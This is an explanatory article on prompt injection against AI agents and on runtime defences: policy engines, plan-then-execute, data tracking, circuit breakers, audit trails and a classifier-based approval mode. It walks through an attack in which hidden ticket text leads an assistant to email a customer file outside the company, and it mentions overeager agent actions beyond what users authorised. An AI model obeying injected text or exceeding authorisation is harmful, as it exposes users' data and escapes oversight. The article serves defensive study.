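# Circuit Breakers and Audit Trails Against Prompt Injection in AI Agents

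## How an injected instruction becomes an action, and where it can be stopped

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them instead of what its user or developer asked for. In a chatbot that can only reply with text, the damage is usually limited to a bad answer. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Injection can do more damage there because an agent may be able to send email, change files and run commands. An instruction that a stranger puts on a web page can therefore lead the agent to act on someone else's systems.

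Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, and the better models of 2026 ignore most of them. Because models still follow some, companies that deploy agents also put runtime controls around the model. These controls are ordinary software, sometimes with a second model or a person in the loop, that can refuse a single action, halt a run or keep a record of it. A written policy, by contrast, is a rule in prose for people or models to follow, with no enforcement mechanism of its own.

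### The agent loop

The model in an agent can act only by writing tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something, such as send an email. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out each request and returns the result. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes the usual pattern, in which the model converts a natural-language request into planned actions and the agent executes them through its tools.

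Take a company whose support staff use an assistant with three tools. One reads support tickets, one opens customer files and one sends email. A staff member asks the assistant to summarise a new ticket. The ticket complains about a failed export, and it also contains text, invisible on the staff member's screen, that tells the assistant to email a customer file to an address outside the company. With no controls in place, a successful attack runs like this:

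1. The harness gives the model the staff member's request, together with the developer's standing instructions and a description of the tools.
2. The model proposes a tool call: read the ticket.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the ticket, hidden text included, to what the model reads next.
4. The model proposes another call. It should be writing the summary by now, but it asks for the customer file.
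5. The harness fetches the file and adds that too.
6. The model proposes an email to the outside address with the file attached.
7. The harness sends the email.
8. The model writes a summary of the failed export, and the run ends.

The harness worked correctly throughout, running every well-formed call it received. The theft required the model to write the request at step 6 and the harness to execute it at step 7, so the theft can still be stopped between those two steps.

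At step 8, the staff member in the example gets a perfectly good summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack that leaves no trace there can succeed without anyone noticing.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types hostile instructions into the prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants them in content the agent reads, such as a web page, email or file. The ticket is an indirect injection, which NIST, the US standards institute, also calls agent hijacking. The victim need not do anything careless. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that the attack may work without any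 direct input from the user. This could happen here if the assistant summarised new tickets automatically overnight.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a form field and a poorly written application pastes it into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's value, so the database engine never interprets the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard. The developer's instructions, the staff member's request and the ticket all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, and a developer's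 instruction to ignore any instructions in tickets is only more text in it.

Developers can make a model less likely to follow injected instructions by training it to give the developer's instructions priority, marking which parts of the prompt are data, and running detectors over incoming text. Marking seems to help. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) had 13 models summarise web pages that contained injected instructions, in 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. That is a large reduction, but it falls short of a parameterised query's guarantee that data won't be executed as instructions.

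David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a highly privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its access. Engineers can fix the classical version, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that they should plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. For the support assistant, that means assuming anyone who can file a ticket can read customer files and send mail from the company's account.

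### The conditions that make an agent dangerous

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The support assistant has all three. If it couldn't read customer files, there would be nothing to steal, and without email it would have no obvious way to send a file out. If only employees could write tickets, an outsider would have no way to inject instructions.

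A way for data to leave the system is the easiest condition to underestimate, because email is only one route. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention that links embedded in an agent's output can also allow exfiltration (moving data out without permission). A company that disables the email tool but still lets the assistant open web addresses may not have removed this condition.

Willison's test also covers only theft. An agent that can delete files can do damage without private data or an outbound channel. Google studied public web pages and reported on 23 April 2026 that a number of sites contained commands that would try to delete every file on a user's machine if the user's AI assistant executed them. Google thought the attempts were unlikely to succeed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state a principle that covers both theft and damage: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input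 should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. But a support assistant that can't open customer files or write to anyone is of little use, so companies that want a useful one keep the dangerous combination and have to manage the risk.

### How often current models follow injected instructions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, runs the most useful comparison across developers. It reports the chance that an attacker gets through within 15 attempts. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which covers the figures of December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run), did worst, at 94.3%. The choice of model alone can change the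 measured risk about forty-fold. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the site where Gray Swan publishes the results, the company keeps its benchmark items private and takes its attacks from public competitions, which should make it harder for a developer to train for the test.

Scores from July 2026 fall in the middle of the range. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes them from the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.

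| Model | Developer | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Ranking Opus 5's 2.0% against Argon's 2.3% would be unwise, because the July scores may come from an earlier version of Gray Swan's injection benchmark than the version 2.0 referred to in its December changelog.

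Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time over 15, so the number of attempts matters. If attempts were independent, a success chance of *p* per attempt would give a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over *k* attempts. With *p* = 0.2% and *k* = 15, that is about 3%, a little above the measured figure. An attacker who can file support tickets for free has no reason to stop at 15, and with *k* = 200 the formula gives 33%. It probably overstates the risk, because a model that resists one attack in a given setting is likely to resist similar ones. Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, are consistent with this. VentureBeat reported from that model's February 2026 system card that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface, with no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If those attempts had been independent,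 success by the 200th would have been all but certain.

The same system card shows that resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but attacks on the graphical-interface agent succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. Anthropic has since reported much better results for browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. However, Anthropic chose the scenarios, and zero failures in 129 independent scenarios would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The same article also cites OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

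OpenAI's own tests suggest that its model resists indirect injection less well than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which an automated attacking model had generated, and on 3.77% of indirect ones. The two rates are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. Self-reported results from different companies are even harder to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose about injection testing and found that they use different benchmarks or datasets.

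Human attackers with time and a prize to win remain the harder test. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model fell to at least one attack.

### How common injected text is on the public web

Few web pages contain prompt injections, and few of those injections attempt theft. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two more sources, which scan internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

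Grouped by purpose, the injections overlap, since one can have several purposes. The largest group, 8,894 injections, is meant to disrupt or degrade any AI system that reads the page, mostly by making it produce garbage. Another 4,093 are defensive, placed by site owners who don't want machines to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 are meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 are meant to obtain secrets or the model's standing instructions. These 13 are relevant to the support-ticket example because they are aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which are often connected to user data and internal systems.

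Google used a similar method in an April 2026 study and got similar results. It searched Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each for known phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. It found pranks, attempts to get a business promoted in AI answers, notices meant to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data. Sophistication was low, and many of the injections seemed to be experiments by individual site owners.

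This study also reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, a figure the trade press has repeated widely. Google published the relative increase without the underlying counts, so it could represent a few dozen pages or several thousand. The figure comes from repeated scans of an archive whose contents change from month to month, so some of the rise may come from those changes. Google interprets the rise as growing interest among attackers, and expects attacks to increase in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attacks become cheaper to automate.

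Neither study is strong evidence about tickets, because both searched public pages for known phrases. They will have missed unusual wording, and an attacker targeting a particular company would write to somewhere private, such as a support inbox, a shared drive or a mailbox. An agent can also pick up a hostile instruction from its own tools, before it opens a ticket. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study by the security vendor Ox Security of 542,207 open-source components, collected between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious (MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools), 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. That figure covers only servers already under suspicion, so it doesn't measure how many MCP servers are hostile overall. Ox also sells protection against such components.

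### Where the attack can be stopped

The first chance to stop an injected instruction is before the model reads the ticket. A filter can look for instructions in the text and remove them, but David C warns against lists of known bad phrases because an attacker can always find another wording. Filters also flag harmless text. A naive search by Google's researchers found mostly articles about prompt injection, and a security company's support desk would have the same problem with tickets from customers who write about the subject.

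Designers can instead limit what the text can influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the plan-then-execute pattern, in which the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it sees any untrusted content. The support assistant's plan would be to read the ticket and write a summary. Sending email is not on the list, so no wording in the ticket can add it. In another of their patterns, which they credit to Willison, a quarantined model with no tools reads the ticket, and a privileged model with tools never sees the text. Both patterns have limits. If the staff member had asked the assistant to email the summary to a colleague, hidden text could still have altered what that email said. And an agent whose next step needs to depend on the ticket's contents can't work from a fixed plan.

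The next opportunity is at step 6, when the model has proposed the email but the harness has not yet sent it. An action check tests a proposed tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Some checks apply fixed rules and others use a second model. Here, the email is suspicious because the recipient is outside the company, the attachment is a customer file, and the task was to summarise a ticket, so the check doesn't need to determine whether the ticket contains an injection. If the decision goes to a person, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions.

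Suppose the check blocks the email and the model tries again with another address, then again with a third. Each block is correct, but the repeated attempts show that something is wrong with the run. A circuit breaker is a rule that watches a run over time and halts it when a stated condition, called the trip condition, is met, such as three blocked actions in a row. David C argues that an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, so monitoring failed tool calls may reveal it early. A breaker that counts blocked actions would miss an attack that works the first time, because the check would have blocked nothing.

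A kill switch also acts during the run, but a person or a monitor has to operate it. It stops the agent and cuts off its access, which for the support assistant means the mail system and the customer files. A security officer might use it after hearing that another company had received the same ticket, even if no breaker had tripped.

After step 7, the file has gone and no control can retrieve it. The company may still have an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the agent read, proposed and did, and of the result of each control's check. An investigator can use it to learn which ticket carried the instruction, which customer to warn and which other runs read the same text. Since the staff member saw only a good summary, the trail may be the only evidence inside the company that anything happened. It can prevent harm only if a person or program examines it while there is still an action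 left to stop.

Vendors often use "circuit breaker" loosely for all four of these controls. A buyer can tell which one a product provides by asking whether it acts before or after the harness runs the call, and whether it checks one call or the whole run.

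## Checking each action against fixed rules

A policy engine is an action check that applies fixed, machine-readable rules and returns the same result for the same input. In the support-ticket example, it would run between steps 6 and 7. It compares the proposed call, and perhaps a record of the run so far, with what the company permits.

### The reference monitor

The idea of checking each action against fixed rules existed in computer security long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel that advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried mainly about legitimate users writing hostile programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data or a device with a list of authorised uses. Every access must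 pass through the monitor, programs must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

The demand for a small monitor makes sense given how little the panel trusted testing. "Tiger teams", who tried to break into systems to expose their flaws, had succeeded in every known case. Anderson adds that if a team failed, the system's security would be unknown.

A harness can meet the first condition if the model has no other way to act. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that all of an agent's external effects happen through tool calls, whose names and typed arguments ordinary code can test. The second condition requires keeping the rules where the agent can't change them. A coding agent that can edit any file on a machine, including the one that holds its own permissions, has no reference monitor in Anderson's sense. The third condition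 is a reason to prefer fixed rules to a classifier or a second model, because people can verify a short rule and the code that applies it by reading them, which they can't do with a language model.

Anderson's panel also doubted that anyone could secure an existing system by adding controls afterwards. That doubt reasonably applies to products advertised as protecting an existing agent with a few lines of configuration. Adding controls to an agent is easier than adding them to a 1972 operating system because the agent's requests already pass through a single point, but this advantage disappears if some of its actions bypass that point.

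### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of a monitor that watches the steps of a run and can do nothing except end it. Such a monitor has no information about what the program would do next, or what it might have done in other circumstances. An enforceable rule therefore has to satisfy these conditions, where P(τ) means "the run τ obeys the rule":

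- The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs the program might have produced.
- A violation is final. If P(τ) is false, P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ, because the monitor has to stop τ without knowing whether later steps would have put things right.
- A violation shows after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false for a whole run σ, it is already false for some opening stretch of σ.

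Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens. A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and there are some that no monitor can enforce.

The rule "no outside email after reading untrusted text" passes the test because the forbidden email is a definite step that nothing later can undo. Schneider's first worked example, "no Send after FileRead", is almost the same rule. His monitor for it has two states, one for before any file has been read and one for after. A FileRead moves the monitor to the second state, where Send is no longer permitted.

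Checking each action can't enforce the rule "do only what the user meant". Suppose a staff member types "deal with this ticket", and the assistant reads the ticket, opens a customer file and emails it to an outside address. The staff member may have wanted the file sent to the customer's new accountant, or an attacker may have written a ticket with the same wording to get a file the staff member didn't want to share. The steps are identical, so no check on them can allow the first run and stop the second. The rule also requires the assistant to complete the task, which this kind of check can't enforce either. If the user asked for a summary, a run that hasn't produced one yet might still do so, so there is no point at which the rule has definitely been broken, and halting the run won't produce the summary.

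A monitor can enforce "only those calls" if someone writes down which calls a request permits. The designs below all replace the user's meaning with something a monitor can test, which has a drawback. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule that follows from it, but may stop harmless runs as well. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids every run is perfectly secure but stops every harmless run too. Several monitors working in tandem enforce all their rules at once, so a company can write separate rules for email and payments.

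### The email rule applied to the support ticket

In pseudocode, the rule for the support assistant needs one piece of memory:

```
when a run starts:
    outside_text_read = false

when a tool returns a result:
    if outsiders can write what this tool reads:
        outside_text_read = true

when the model proposes a tool call:
    if the tool is send_email
       and outside_text_read is true
       and any recipient is outside the company:
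        block the call
    else:
        allow the call
```

Applied to the attack from the ticket, with the same step numbers as before, it works like this:

| Step | Event | outside_text_read | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Model proposes reading the ticket | false | Allow |
| 3 | Harness returns the ticket, hidden text included | changes to true | None needed |
| 4 | Model proposes opening the customer file | true | Allow |
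| 5 | Harness returns the file | true | None needed |
| 6 | Model proposes emailing the file to the outside address | true | Block |

The model did everything the attacker wanted, but the file stayed inside the company. Schneider's monitor would end the run at step 6. A policy engine can instead refuse only that call and return an error message, so the model can still write the summary. Schneider sees no material difference between halting and replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one.

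Customers are outside the company too, so under this rule a support assistant can't answer the person who wrote the ticket. The company could make an exception for the email address on the customer's account, as long as the address comes from the account record and not from the text of the ticket. But an attacker who is also a customer could then have somebody else's file sent to his own registered address, so the exception must also require that any attached file belongs to the same customer. A realistic rule soon has to cover tool arguments and where the data came from, as well as the names of tools.

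### Rule languages

A rule language gives developers a standard way to write such conditions, separate from the rest of the harness. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One example rule triggers on a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. Other enforcements stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model to re-examine its plan. This last option loses the predictability of a fixed rule because the outcome then depends on the model.

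Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand from descriptions of risks, then tested them on a code-writing agent given 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They report preventing over 90% of unsafe executions. Their category counts add up to 333 programs flagged out of 422 that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. After inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers let 58 run because the code could do no harm, so about one in six alarms was false.

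One experiment measured how fixed rules affected an agent that controls a robot. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about 7% of the safe tasks it could otherwise do.

In both tests, the dangerous instruction came from the user rather than from prompt injection, and the rule writers had descriptions of the hazards. The results show that rules can express known dangers and be checked with little delay (evaluating one took under 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds). They are little evidence of how well rules would stop an attacker who is looking for a gap in them.

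Shi and colleagues tested against injection directly, and they start from the opposite default. AgentSpec lets a call through unless a rule catches it, whereas Progent blocks a call unless a rule allows it. If the staff member asks for a summary of ticket 4821, the whole rule set could be one line:

```
allow read_ticket when ticket_id == 4821
```

The engine would then block the request for the customer file at step 4, before the email comes up. Developers can also write "forbid" rules, which override "allow" rules.

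Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so in Progent a language model writes it from the user's request before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model also proposes changes as the run goes on. Injected text can influence these proposals, so an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, compares each proposed list with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that list P allows. A change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), that is, if the new list allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. If an injection causes the model to propose a new permission to send email, the solver will classify the change as an expansion, and it won't take effect automatically.

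Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks of simulated tasks with planted injections. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten agent scenarios. They report that the completion rate for harmless tasks was maintained on AgentDojo and comparable on ASB. With other models and no attack, they found that agents completed as many tasks as before or marginally fewer. Models that already resist injection have less to gain. For Claude Sonnet 4, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

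Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% attack success rate in a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver can't block any expansions in that setting, so the figure mostly reflects how well GPT-4o writes and revises the rules. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do, which matters because tired reviewers readily approve unsafe actions.

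Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an open-source engine that intercepts every agent action before execution. Developers can write its rules in YAML, a plain configuration format, or in Rego or Cedar, two existing policy languages. Microsoft claims that 99% of checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. The announcement doesn't report how well the toolkit stops attacks or how many tasks fail because of it. It mentions more than 9,500 tests, but these appear to be ordinary software tests.

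Microsoft also describes the engine as stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between calls. The email rule depends on whether the run has already read a ticket, so another part of the system has to record that fact and supply it with each request. A mistake there would defeat the rule even if the engine were flawless.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted text

Progent's rules can change while the agent works, but a plan-then-execute agent keeps to the list of calls it started with. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan fixes the recipient as well as the calls, so a hostile calendar entry can alter only the body of the email. They compare this to control-flow integrity, which stops an attacker from changing which instructions an ordinary program runs and in what order.

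Shi and colleagues came close to testing this idea when they switched off Progent's updates, so that the rules came from the user's request alone. Attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5%, compared with 39.9% with no defence. They again say that usefulness was maintained, although allowing updates improved both usefulness and security. They also tested a cruder method in which a model picks the tools in advance but doesn't restrict their arguments. It failed more tasks and let more attacks through than Progent, because it either removes a tool that the task needs or permits every use of it.

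A fixed plan is no use when the next step depends on what the agent reads. In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks the agent to do whatever a to-do email from Alice says. Many AgentDojo requests state their goal clearly, which helps explain why fixed rules do so well there. A company whose staff mostly type vague requests such as "deal with this" should expect fixed rules to work less well.

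Stricter patterns limit what an agent can do in return for firmer guarantees. In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a list of predefined actions and never receives their results, so nothing in the results can influence it. That suits a chatbot that sends customers a link to their last order, but not an assistant that has to read tickets to summarise them. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns an answer in a narrow format. If the only answer allowed is whether the file is an invoice, a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice.

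### Tracking where data came from

Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can manipulate the arguments passed to its tool calls. Data tracking is meant to prevent this by recording where each value came from and checking the value before a tool call uses it.

The approach builds on Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a ticket, the privileged model receives only a placeholder such as $VAR$, which it can pass to a tool without reading the address. Ordinary software fills in the real address when the tool call runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a fuller version, code-then-execute, in which the privileged model turns the user's request into a program.

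CaMeL, the system in Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), works this way. Its interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a label that says where it came from and who may receive it. Security rules test those labels before a tool call goes ahead. If a staff member asks the support assistant to send the customer on ticket 4821 their latest invoice, a program in this style might be:

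```
ticket  = read_ticket(4821)
account = open_account(ticket.account_id)
send_email(to = account.email, attach = account.latest_invoice)
```

The ticketing software sets the account number, and the address comes from the company's own records. Hidden text in the ticket cannot affect either, and it never reaches the model that wrote the program. If the staff member asks the assistant to use the address given in the ticket, the program has to extract it from the customer's text. The address is therefore labeled untrusted, and a rule can block the email or refer it to a person. The same rule would apply to an honest customer who has changed address.

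Schneider's result explains why that kind of loss is hard to avoid. Whether information has flowed from one value to another depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs, so a monitor of a single run can't enforce "no leak" exactly and has to enforce something stricter. The problem is worse with language models because anything a model writes may depend on everything it has read. A tracker that accounts for this would label all the output untrusted after one hostile ticket. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that placeholders reduce such over-labelling while keeping a deterministic guarantee, but that existing tracking methods, including placeholders, slow agents down considerably.

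According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL reduces the agent's usefulness and requires developers to change its internal architecture, while FIDES, another tracking system, requires someone to label the data sources in advance. Shi and colleagues developed a rival design, but their criticisms are plausible.

A looser rule can recover some of the lost tasks. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can enforce a "toxic-flow" rule, which permits all file reads and blocks an email only if both untrusted input and sensitive data have reached the agent's context. Under that rule, the support assistant could answer a customer's question as long as it hadn't opened a customer file. The agent in the FORGE tests completed its harmless task in all five trials of every configuration. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that failed such a task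 40% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing all five trials.

### Who writes the rules

An engine enforces its rules even when they are wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point, arguing that its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules and that writing rules by hand is error-prone.

A few rules can cover many cases. Wang and colleagues covered their 750 risky coding instructions with 25 rules, and a single rule about pouring liquids prevented 96 hazards for a robot. A model can also write the rules. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and they caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest. Some of the misses came from rules that protected only the files named in the examples and ignored similar ones. Rules can also be too broad. For the robot, o1 turned a vague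 instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

*Extending the Formalism* also warns that injected text may cause Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver protects against this only if someone is willing to reject an expansion of the agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user can undermine the protection by approving a bad expansion or wording the original request ambiguously.

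The objection matters more for general-purpose agents than for narrow ones. A team whose support agent has three tools and handles a dozen common requests can write the rules in an afternoon and correct them as staff complain. For a general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask for almost anything, a model will have to write most of the rules, and their quality must also be tested.

### Harmful arguments to permitted tools

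If the task requires email, the engine has to allow some email. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a design for a harness with built-in permissions. One of the threats it lists is a model that uses a legitimate capability for an unintended purpose. It proposes context-aware authorisation and user consent, but claims no formal guarantee of safety.

Rules on arguments deal with part of the problem. They can restrict recipients, cap the amount of a payment or require that an attachment belong to the right customer, and data tracking can add conditions on where each value came from. Free text is harder to check. If the staff member asks the assistant to email the summary to a colleague, a hostile ticket can cause the assistant to write that the customer has already paid. The tool, the recipient and the format are all correct, and no rule of this kind can check whether the sentence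 is true.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among valid options. A related problem caused most of Progent's failures on ASB. The attacker's tools had names and descriptions so similar to those of harmless tools that Shi and colleagues doubt a person could tell them apart without knowing which to trust. Fixed rules limit an attacker to what the task allows, so they help a lot with a narrow task such as writing a summary but only a little with a broad one such as "manage my inbox".

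### Effects outside the checked path

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers disclosed in 2025 and Microsoft has since fixed, violated the reference monitor's first condition. An email from an outsider could cause Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to leak internal data when its answer was displayed, even if the user clicked nothing. The leak did not require a call to an email tool, so a rule on outgoing email would not have applied.

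A developer can bring the missing route under the monitor by treating the display of an answer as an action and applying rules to the links and images the answer may contain. Finding every such route is difficult. Progent's proxy mode, which protects an agent without changes to its code, doesn't cover tools built into the agent, although its library mode does. Progent also can't yet handle agents that work by clicking on a screen, because each action is a position in an image and has no named arguments to test.

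Tools that run code raise a similar problem, since one permitted call can read a file and contact a server. For such calls, AgentSpec checks the program's source code before it runs. Wang and colleagues consider this a sufficient initial safeguard but say that tracing how data moves through the program would make it more accurate. A company can also limit the environment where the code runs, for example by cutting off its network access, so that the protection doesn't depend on predicting what the program will do.

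The engine can never stop an attack that tricks a staff member into taking the harmful action. A hostile ticket can make the assistant write in its summary that the customer has asked for her file to be sent to a new address. If the staff member believes this and sends the file from their own mailbox, the engine has nothing to block, because the assistant has made no forbidden call.

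## Checking each action with a second model

A policy engine can block an email to an outside address, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the email sent. An email telling a customer that the export works again is expected if a staff member asked the support assistant to send it, but it is a sign of an attack if she asked for a summary. A language model can compare the request with the proposed tool call and assess whether the call follows from the request. Some developers therefore use a second model to check actions, though they give up the predictability of fixed rules.

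People can also judge each action, but they soon stop doing so carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they do read a proposal when it is rare and substantial. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoided the requests altogether by starting with permission checks switched off.

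### How auto mode decides

Auto mode gives the job of approving actions to a model. Anthropic sorts the actions that Claude Code proposes into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has already allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic's reason is that developers can review them later through version control, which records changes to a project's files.
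3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each call. This tier includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Many users had already written broad rules, such as allowing any command that runs a Python program. Auto mode suspends rules like that because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

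In March the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from a fixed template of instructions. The template includes more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as irreversibly destroying data, sending internal data outside, turning off logging and searching for usable passwords. After checking these rules and a short list of exceptions, the classifier decides whether the user authorised the action. It interprets authorisation strictly, so a developer who types "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) has not authorised the agent to delete a batch of them. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

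The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task, though repeated denials halt the run.

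### What the classifier reads

Auto mode also scans tool results, such as web pages and file contents, before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the scan adds a warning to distrust the content and keep to what the user asked for. The suspicious text stays in place, so the agent loses no information if the alarm is false.

The classifier, by contrast, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the tool results. If the support assistant had this kind of check, the classifier would receive three things at step 6 of the attack: the staff member's request for a summary, the calls that read the ticket and opened the customer file, and the proposed email. It wouldn't need the ticket to reach the right answer, because the staff member asked for a summary, not for a customer file to be sent to an outside address. And since the classifier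 wouldn't receive the ticket, the hidden text couldn't directly influence it.

Anthropic also removes the agent's own prose, in case it contains a persuasive but wrong justification for the next action. When the company added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

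The classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or made it up. The classifier also does no better than Schneider's monitor on the request "deal with this ticket", since a legitimate ticket and a malicious one can lead to the same calls.

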